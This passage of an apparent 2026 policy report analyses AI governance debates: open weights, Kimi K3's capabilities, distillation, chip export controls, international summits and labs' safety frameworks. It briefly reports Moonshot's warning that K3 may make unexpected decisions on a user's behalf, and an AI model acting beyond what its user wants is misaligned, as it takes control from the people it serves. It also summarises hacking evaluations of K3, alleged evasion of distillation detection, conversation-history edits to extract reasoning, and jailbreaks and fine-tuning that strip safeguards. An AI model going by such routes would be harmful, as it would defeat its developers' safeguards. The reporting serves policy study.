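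His essay also includes a problem for his own theory. He writes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to remain competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But he doesn't say how to hold a company to that division, and a company in a close race would be tempted to break it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments for a pause, according to Fortune (2026).

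Wide access does not require open weights. Meta could offer billions of people a free model on its own computers and still withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Open weights also protect users from Meta itself and from any government that orders Meta to cut them off. Zuckerberg has been less consistent about releasing open weights than about wide access. In July 2025 he said Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). In August 2026 he promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

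### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). On 24 July, Huang responded with his first post on X, sharing an open letter against such restrictions. He wrote that "open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity", speed up innovation and enable sovereignty, according to Fortune (2026).

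The full letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and Mistral, as well as Google and OpenAI, which signed after the first day. Anthropic did not sign.

Much of the letter is about business. Open weights let a start-up build on an advanced model without training one, and let a company keep its data on its own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also expect a large community of researchers to find more weaknesses than one company could. They admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace.

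Amodei agreed with most of the business case but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wants to settle the question by testing each model. The letter, by contrast, calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

This difference over evidence matters more than the general argument about openness. The signatories and Amodei could probably agree on a law if "demonstrated" harm includes a dangerous result in a laboratory test. If it means only harm that people have already suffered, the law would come too late to restrict the model that caused it. The signatories do not define "demonstrated", which may have made it easier for companies with different views to sign.

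Amodei also said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He thinks a ban on American companies using Chinese models would do little about either of his main fears. China could train its most dangerous model in secret for its army and security services, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing open models. He is right about this, but the second point also weakens his own proposal for an American testing law, which would not stop a criminal from downloading an untested Chinese model. He acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because they threaten China too.

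### How dangerous Kimi K3 was

K3 made the argument less theoretical because it was capable and cheap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models the company tested. According to Fortune (2026), K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces), while Fable cost $50. DoorDash and the coding company Cursor had already used earlier Kimi models.

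British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, according to CAISI (2026). But K3 did not gain full control over what the target program did in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

The testers also gave K3 initial access to a simulated company network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two strongest models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results do not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting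 any of this.

In a study that did not cover K3, AISI estimated that the leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair flaws before attackers can download something similar.

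Both sides can use these findings. Limiting access to the best models gives defenders a head start, as Anthropic intended when it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But the head start is short, and no American company can extend it by keeping its weights private if a Chinese company releases a comparable model. A few months may be enough to fix the most important software, but that is far too little time to build biological defences if Amodei is right that they take years.

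Zuckerberg proposes a different head start, in which developers would give the government early versions of a model during training, along with engineers to help it secure critical systems. This would not delay the model's public release. It could help defend against hacking, but the government would have no power to block a release if repairs to those systems were unfinished, and Moonshot would not take part.

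The administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After an industry outcry, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's August testing framework left out open models. The exemption suited the letter's signatories, but it meant that the federal review did not cover models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

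### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost. Developers often distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He said the company had run a large, covert operation that switched access methods to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

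Fable probably does not explain most of K3's ability. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to develop a model of K3's size from scratch. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models.

Amodei wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation because it lets Chinese developers partly get around the limits on their chips. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. The letter's signatories want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying, and Amodei agrees. Zuckerberg goes further and defends a general principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." The principle would benefit Meta, which could learn from the companies it has been trying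 to catch up with.

Anthropic has also tried technical defences. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), the company stopped users in October from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October, the US government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened to in July.

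### Chip export controls

The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies. Amodei wants to tighten these export controls, stop smuggling and block sales of chipmaking equipment. He argues that if scaling laws hold, China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, because it cannot make enough advanced ones itself. He considers the controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from gaining a permanent military advantage, and he hopes they will also slow the training of dangerous models that American law cannot reach.

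| Developer | Position on chip sales to China |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighten the controls and enforce them better |
| OpenAI | Keep China in the most restricted group of countries (2025) |
| Microsoft | Make chipmakers serve American buyers first (2025) |
| Meta | Continue the controls |
| Nvidia | Relax the controls |

OpenAI set out its position in its March 2025 proposals for the US AI Action Plan, where it also sought easier exports to friendly countries. Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American customers first claim on scarce chips. As one of the largest chip buyers, Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in the bill.

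Zuckerberg thinks the chip export controls have successfully slowed foreign developers. He also opposes restrictions on using foreign open models, so he would let Americans use Chinese models while making it harder for Chinese companies to build them. This makes sense as a plan for American leadership but fits less well with his idea that competing powers keep one another safe. He resolves the conflict by saying the leading AI systems should reflect democratic values, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting the controls.

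In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years and that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but his argument deserves an answer, because if China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will have given up both the revenue and the influence that came from supplying Chinese companies. Amodei's reply depends on when the most important advances come. He expects them within a few years, so a Chinese chip industry that catches up in ten would matter much less to him.

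### What China's compute gap shows

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

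The fourteen-fold difference is between single sites, not between the two countries' total computing power. Chinese developers can spread their work over several data centres, and some have used computers abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. If so, K3 is weak evidence that export controls don't matter, because Moonshot needed restricted chips and found a way around the rules.

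In November Washington tightened its limits on some advanced computing outside China. Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model might slip to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).

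Assume each new Moonshot model is six months behind the frontier at release and falls further behind until the next one replaces it. Moonshot's best model would then be nine months behind on average with a release every six months, and twelve months behind with a release every twelve. If cutting off the overseas chips caused that slowdown, defenders would gain about three months, or somewhat longer if the shortage also made each new model weaker. The extra time would be useful, but dangerous abilities would still spread.

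The compute gap therefore supports Amodei's fear about China building the world's most powerful AI more than his fear about misuse. The gap makes such AI harder for China to build, which helps democracies keep the lead that he says limits how far they can slow down. But Chinese companies have released models within months of the frontier despite the gap, so chip controls cannot replace safeguards against misuse.

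The export controls may even encourage Chinese developers to release their models' weights. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of customers, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3, which is far beyond most individuals' budgets but affordable for many companies. Chinese developers have other reasons to release weights, such as attracting developers abroad, so it is hard to tell how much the chip shortage contributes.

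### Chinese developers and Mistral

The leading Chinese developers have said more about why they release open models than about how they would manage the risks. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, said in March 2026 that open models were becoming the new standard and that chipmakers often had to use them to prove their hardware's performance, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026). Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that he wanted the company's Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era, meaning a free system that everyone else builds on.

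DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a more idealistic reason for openness in a 2024 interview. He thought a closed model gave a company only a brief advantage, and that sharing research earned respect and attracted talented people. He also said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for DeepSeek than funding, which is some evidence against Huang's claim that the controls failed.

Moonshot's launch post for K3 has no section on misuse or safety testing. Moonshot does warn of "excessive proactiveness", where the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advises customers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. It lists this behaviour as a product limitation, whereas an American developer might discuss it as a problem of control.

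DeepSeek has been more direct about danger. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, the company acknowledged that jailbreaks could produce plans for making explosives, and that users could remove a public model's protections through further training. At a conference that November, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said he was positive about AI but worried about its effect on society, particularly on jobs. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so it evidently judged the risk acceptable for that model. Neither statement specifies how dangerous a future model would have to be for the company to keep it closed.

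Zhipu made a firmer promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside Western companies at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set limits beyond which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but this did not stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and publishing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, after launching it in August, according to NIST.

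Chinese developers also have less freedom to debate regulation in public than American ones do. Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, with particular attention to political content. Beijing was also apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open weights, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* cites concern in Beijing that open models could threaten Communist Party rule. Export limits would be a step toward what Amodei fears, an authoritarian state that keeps its best models secret.

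Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has been sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts. "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times in 2024. He has argued for regulating what people do with AI instead of the underlying models, and in July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act for two years. Mistral nevertheless signed the EU's code of practice that month. It also signed a letter about American AI leadership, which fits its interests as a European company because it gains when customers can choose a model that no foreign supplier can switch off.

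## International summits and a global body

National laws cannot fully control AI that crosses borders, as the release of Kimi K3 showed. Governments have held international AI summits since 2023, and the leading developers have made voluntary promises at them. In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each proposed a more permanent arrangement. Amodei wants democracies to share AI technology among themselves and deny it to their adversaries. Altman would offer the technology to countries and companies that follow agreed rules. Hassabis wants an American standards body whose tests other democracies could later adopt. All three plans need American leadership, but by September the Trump administration was preparing to urge other countries not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

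### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. It focused on the most capable models, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that such models could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

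In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set limits on the risks they would accept. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Nvidia joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the original signatories.

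The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. But each company would choose its own limits and judge whether its models had reached them, so even a company with a very permissive framework could keep the promise.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, public services and the environment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little about national security.

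In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects that should top the next summit's agenda. One was keeping democracies ahead in AI. He wanted governments to give much more attention to who controls chips and chipmaking equipment, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to become militarily dominant.

He also raised the risks of people misusing AI and of models acting on their own. He welcomed the Seoul commitments but wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the dangers. His last concern was the economic transition, since powerful AI might change the labour market more than anything before it. He asked governments to start by measuring AI's effects on work, as Anthropic had just begun to do with data on how people use Claude.

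The summit did have a strand on the future of work, so his complaint on that subject was mainly about urgency. His request about democracies' lead was harder to meet, because governments could hardly plan how to stay ahead of China at a meeting China attended. That may be why he later proposed a separate club.

Other companies were more interested in growth. Google's Sundar Pichai told the summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Altman argued in *Le Monde* that Europe had to let innovators innovate if it wanted growth and jobs. Mistral's Mensch announced a multibillion-euro data centre near Paris, and Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

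These companies did take some safety measures. Google and OpenAI backed a new nonprofit that makes free online safety tools, and Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks that month, as they had promised in Seoul. But the companies could take these measures by themselves, whereas Amodei was asking governments to act.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and stressed access to AI for poorer countries. Altman revived an idea there that OpenAI had first suggested in 2023. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and that this body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed. He also warned against concentrating AI in too few hands and, according to Digital Watch's summary of the speech,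 *Keynote-Sam Altman*, said people needed agency and collective power as well as AI tools.

Amodei again raised his concerns from Paris about models that act on their own, misuse and job losses. Hassabis called for urgent research into AI's threats and for regulation aimed at the real risks. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI for the global South by the end of the decade. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

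*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summits have grown in size and participation. The summit in India led to a New Delhi Declaration and the naming of future hosts. This growth gives more countries a say but makes agreement on frontier models harder, because most attending countries have no company that trains one and many have more immediate worries.

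### The G7 lunch in Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in the French Alps from 15 to 17 June 2026. On the last day, they held a working lunch with Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mensch, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang and other executives. Altman also met separately with many heads of state and repeatedly heard that their countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

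Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best models. Nobody mentioned the order directly at the lunch, people familiar with the talks said, but Europeans had reason to worry about relying on American AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that letting Europeans use the best models safely was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States, according to The National (2026).

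All three American lab leaders told governments to hurry. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within one to two years, while Hassabis spoke of three to five. Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). They talked mostly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and war, and hardly at all about jobs, one of the three subjects Amodei had said were neglected at the Paris summit.

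The AI executives disagreed about who should have access to the technology. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported that, according to a source who spoke to CNBC, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a trade in chips that excluded China. Altman said that once safeguards were in place, governments "must err toward human liberty", and warned that the real dangers of AI could become an excuse for giving power to a few. Hassabis asked for a U.S.-led technical standards body supported by the leading labs.

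OpenAI's Lehane said after the lunch that countries and businesses had been "coalescing" around a forum for democracies to set standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Lehane was describing support for his own company's idea, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, wrote that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

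The official results were modest. The G7 (2026) asked its finance ministers and central bank governors to respond to the rapid advance of frontier models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that they were asked to assess how those models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The scheme would address von der Leyen's concern, but the United States would still decide which countries to trust.

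### Three designs for a global body

Amodei proposed a coalition of countries in the June essay in which he also called for binding American law. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and work together to keep them from adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules so that companies would not have to satisfy a different set in every country. They would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI and share its benefits, for example by testing and approving new medicines together. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

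Altman described his proposed forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI can do, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would sit on it. He wanted it to govern the labs as well, and to protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He modelled it on the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

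Hassabis would start with an American body, his proposed industry-funded standards organization. It would test foreign models as well as American ones, and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. He told the G7 that it should cooperate closely with other democracies. Axios reported that he had briefed European officials on the plan before publishing it.

| | Amodei's coalition | Altman's forum | Hassabis's standards body |
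|---|---|---|---|
| First members | Like-minded democracies | Countries and companies that accept the rules | The US government and AI industry |
| Reason to comply | Chips, defence and economic benefits | Access to frontier models | Access to the US market, once tests are compulsory |
| China | Outside unless it meets the coalition's standards | Could join in principle | No clear role, but its models would face the same tests |
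| Countries without frontier developers | Can join if they meet the standards | Get access if they follow the rules | Could use the standards, with no promised vote |

The designs overlap more than the table suggests. In 2024, Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make sure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one, according to Axios (2024). Amodei hopes that his coalition will eventually include the whole world. They differ mainly on who could join at the start. Altman would admit anyone who follows the safety rules, while Amodei would also consider how a government treats its own people.

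The United States, which Amodei wants to lead the coalition, would not currently pass his entry test. Members would need safeguards against AI-powered repression similar to those he proposes for the United States, including a ban on agencies buying people's data for mass surveillance. American law still allows such purchases. Either Congress would have to change the law first or the coalition would have to excuse its most powerful member, which would make it harder to hold anyone else to the rule.

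### What would make countries follow the rules

Altman's forum would depend on countries wanting American models, so it would have less influence as the alternatives improve. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 100 units to a country, and a free Chinese model is worth 85. The country would lose only 15 units by switching, so it would have no reason to accept rules whose burdens exceed that. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Altman's article appeared. If open models stay only a few months behind, the forum could ask for little more than light rules.

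Chips give Amodei's coalition more leverage than models do, because they are much harder to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. But denying a country chips mainly limits what it can build or run on a large scale in future, and does not take away a model that someone has already downloaded.

If its tests became compulsory, the body Hassabis proposes could use access to the American market as strong leverage over companies that sell there. He thinks companies would also want the "frontier" label for its prestige. Neither incentive would matter much to a developer that publishes its model weights abroad and earns little in the United States.

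The comparison with the IAEA points to a further difficulty for all three. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. In AI, the countries that build the most dangerous systems most need inspecting, but they are also the hardest to influence with an offer of access because they already have the technology.

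Altman told the G7 that OpenAI is an American company and that American law will govern it. An international forum could therefore restrain OpenAI only if the United States turned the forum's standards into law. The forum could still be useful. Bank regulators agree on international capital rules, known as Basel III, which have no force until national authorities adopt and enforce them. AI standards could work the same way, but Congress would first have to pass the kind of testing law that has stalled.

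Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites two precedents, Basel III and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force can blacklist a country, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to do business there. The article argues that a voluntary AI standard would be only a suggestion, and that companies would like a purely technical process because it would let them appear accountable without being so.

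The paper also calls for civil society to take part and for the standards to cover competition, such as whether a company that owns the best models and chips gives smaller businesses fair access. The case for outside participation is strong, since governments and AI companies both have reasons to overlook harms to the public. Adding competition is riskier, because Amodei's argument for a short list of dangers in American law applies even more to a treaty or forum, where dozens of governments would have to agree on each addition.

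Any of these bodies would also need to know whether members were keeping their promises. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium plant, but SiliconANGLE points out that companies train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility. Outsiders can estimate a large site's computing power, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but they cannot tell from that what the site is used for. The embedded evaluators that Amodei later proposed could find out, and an international body would probably need something like them in every participating country.

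### China's place

It is unclear whether Altman wants China in his forum. He cited the IAEA, which has included both the United States and its main rival since the Cold War, partly because rival powers had managed to govern a dangerous technology together. But Lehane described the idea at the G7 as a forum for "the different democratic countries". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis. China belongs to that board, so Carney's comparison suggests a forum that would include China.

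Leaving China out of an international forum would make agreement easier and protect the democracies' lead in AI. But Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek release the most capable open models, and a forum that could not influence them would have little effect on who can download models with dangerous abilities.

Amodei would deny China chips while seeking limited agreements with it on dangers that threaten everyone, such as biological weapons. This combination has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, but the two sides still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Those agreements were much easier to check than a promise about how a company trains its models, however, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

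China has been building its own institutions. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding signatories and is headquartered in Shanghai. None of the signatories is a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The organisation concentrates on infrastructure and training for developing countries. China also works through groups such as BRICS and supports a leading role for the United Nations, according to The Next Web (2026). The Next Web also reported that the United States and China had agreed in May to work together on AI guardrails but had released few details.

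The two organisations would not necessarily compete on safety, since China's would focus more on offering developing countries technology than on setting rules. But China's offer comes without safety conditions, which could undermine Altman's plan, because a government that can get AI and data centres from China has less need to accept the standards of an American-led forum.

### Countries without frontier developers

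Most countries will use frontier AI built by others, but some have more bargaining power than others. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply parts of the chip industry that the United States cannot easily replace. They could demand a real say in Amodei's coalition in return for joining its export controls, which would cost their companies sales in China.

Kenya, which sent a guest to the G7 summit, has no such advantage. Under Altman's forum, Kenya could get access to the best American models by following rules it had little part in writing. Amodei's coalition might offer more, including chips and quicker approval of new medicines, but it would set political conditions and expect Kenya to take sides against China. If Hassabis's body published its results, Kenya would get the findings of good tests without having to give anything in return, but it would not be promised any access.

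A country that joined either Amodei's coalition or Altman's forum would need to know that the United States would keep its commitments. The June order gave countries reason to doubt this, because it cut off allies and adversaries alike, without notice, over a dispute that did not involve those allies. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) described growing calls in Europe for technological independence even before the lunch began. Guaranteeing members notice and a right of appeal would make both designs more attractive, and Amodei already wants similar protections for American companies.

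The United Nations offers poorer countries a more equal voice, but the American labs have shown less interest in it. Semafor reported that the leaders of the American frontier labs did not attend the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July. They had all attended the G7. Their choice makes sense if they wanted to reach the governments with the most influence over AI, but it fits poorly with Altman's statement that everyone on Earth should decide for themselves how to use the technology.

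Some developers have little reason to want a global body. Zuckerberg argues that competing powers will keep one another in check, which would give him grounds to distrust a single organisation that controlled access. Mistral benefits when European governments worry about depending on American companies, so an American-led forum that guaranteed access would weaken one of its main selling points.

### Washington and the G20

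All three men wanted the US administration to lead, but on 1 September, Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, reported that a White House official had said Washington would press G20 countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including China, India and Russia, and the United States held its presidency in 2026.

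The next day, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, adopted a text close to the American position. The text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), urges countries to write their own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" when they do. It still allows them to take part in international discussions.

Sovereignty does not rule out any of the three designs, since Amodei's coalition would leave each country's authority intact and Altman assured the G7 countries that he respected theirs. Countries could also adopt the same standards without creating a new organisation. But a forum that certified countries or withheld technology from them would be an oversight body in the ordinary sense. The administration considered an American version of Hassabis's body in July, so it seems to object more to foreign or shared control than to testing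 itself.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer after the G7 summit, was already presenting Britain as an honest broker in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction.

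Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the proposed "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

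The leading American labs could accept most of this without changing their stated positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all support outside testing, and Microsoft's draft code makes human control its first priority. Agreement will be harder once the guardrails become specific. If the third guardrail let an expert delay a release, OpenAI would have to give up its opposition to a veto. The fourth could also divide the companies, because keeping AI away from bad actors might mean restricting open weights.

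Britain has some technical experience to contribute. AISI has tested many of the leading models and is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered its expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot afford their own testers. But Britain has put off its own AI law until after an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries to accept binding checks if it had already imposed them on companies at home.

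Strong rules are hard to agree in the G20 because it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text. But an agreement there would be more valuable than one among democracies because the G20 includes China. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 partly because it was too vague, and a compact that both the United States and China could sign may be similarly vague. A common format for reporting serious AI incidents might be more achievable, since it would build on the hotline between the two countries and would not require a new organisation.

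Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement and planned to speak to Altman soon afterwards. He asked both men what they were seeing in their research and what governments should do. Developers made their clearest promise in Britain that week by signing a separate document, the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting between King Charles III and the industry two months earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed its ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, drafted the principles, and signing them does not commit a company to the Compact.

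## Whether the companies' conduct matches their positions

A company's sacrifices in sales, time, money or freedom of action are better evidence of its beliefs than the principles it signs, because signing requires almost no sacrifice. By that standard, Anthropic has done the most to back its warnings and OpenAI somewhat less, while Google DeepMind and xAI have done little since Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay. Meta has mostly acted as Zuckerberg says it should, but he calls for little restraint.

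| Developer | Promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous | Political money | Conduct since mid-September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only if rivals do the same | $20 million to a group that supports AI rules | Delayed training, paused general releases, gave evaluators access |
| OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Large personal donations by its president | Delayed training, postponed its stock market listing |
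| Google DeepMind | Weakened | Corporate lobbying | Four new models in seven weeks |
| Meta | Weakened | $65 million for state elections | New Muse models |
| Microsoft | Made in 2025 | Corporate lobbying | Consulted on a draft code for 2027 |
| xAI | None with a clear procedure | Musk's personal donations | Preparing Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 |

### What the safety frameworks promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made an unusually strict promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models' abilities outran its safety measures (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026, the company released a third version without that promise (Anthropic, 2026). According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

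The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives a fuller explanation. Anthropic relies on its argument against pausing unilaterally, and adds that a company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this has not happened yet. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will follow the stricter industry list only when it is confident that its rivals are doing the same.

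Anthropic's commitments for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for the most dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to such a weapon and to advise policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would gain little from using or stealing the model. That would probably require security that could stop most operations by leading state hackers. The difference between the two lists is Anthropic's own estimate of how far its guaranteed measures fall short of what safety requires.

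Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust. He identifies Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, as an advocate of the change. Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. This view has some merit, since a rigid promise can force a company to spend effort on measures that no longer help. But in 2023 Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on its rivals' behaviour, and it didn't. By dropping that promise when competition made it difficult to keep, the company has made its other promises harder to rely on.

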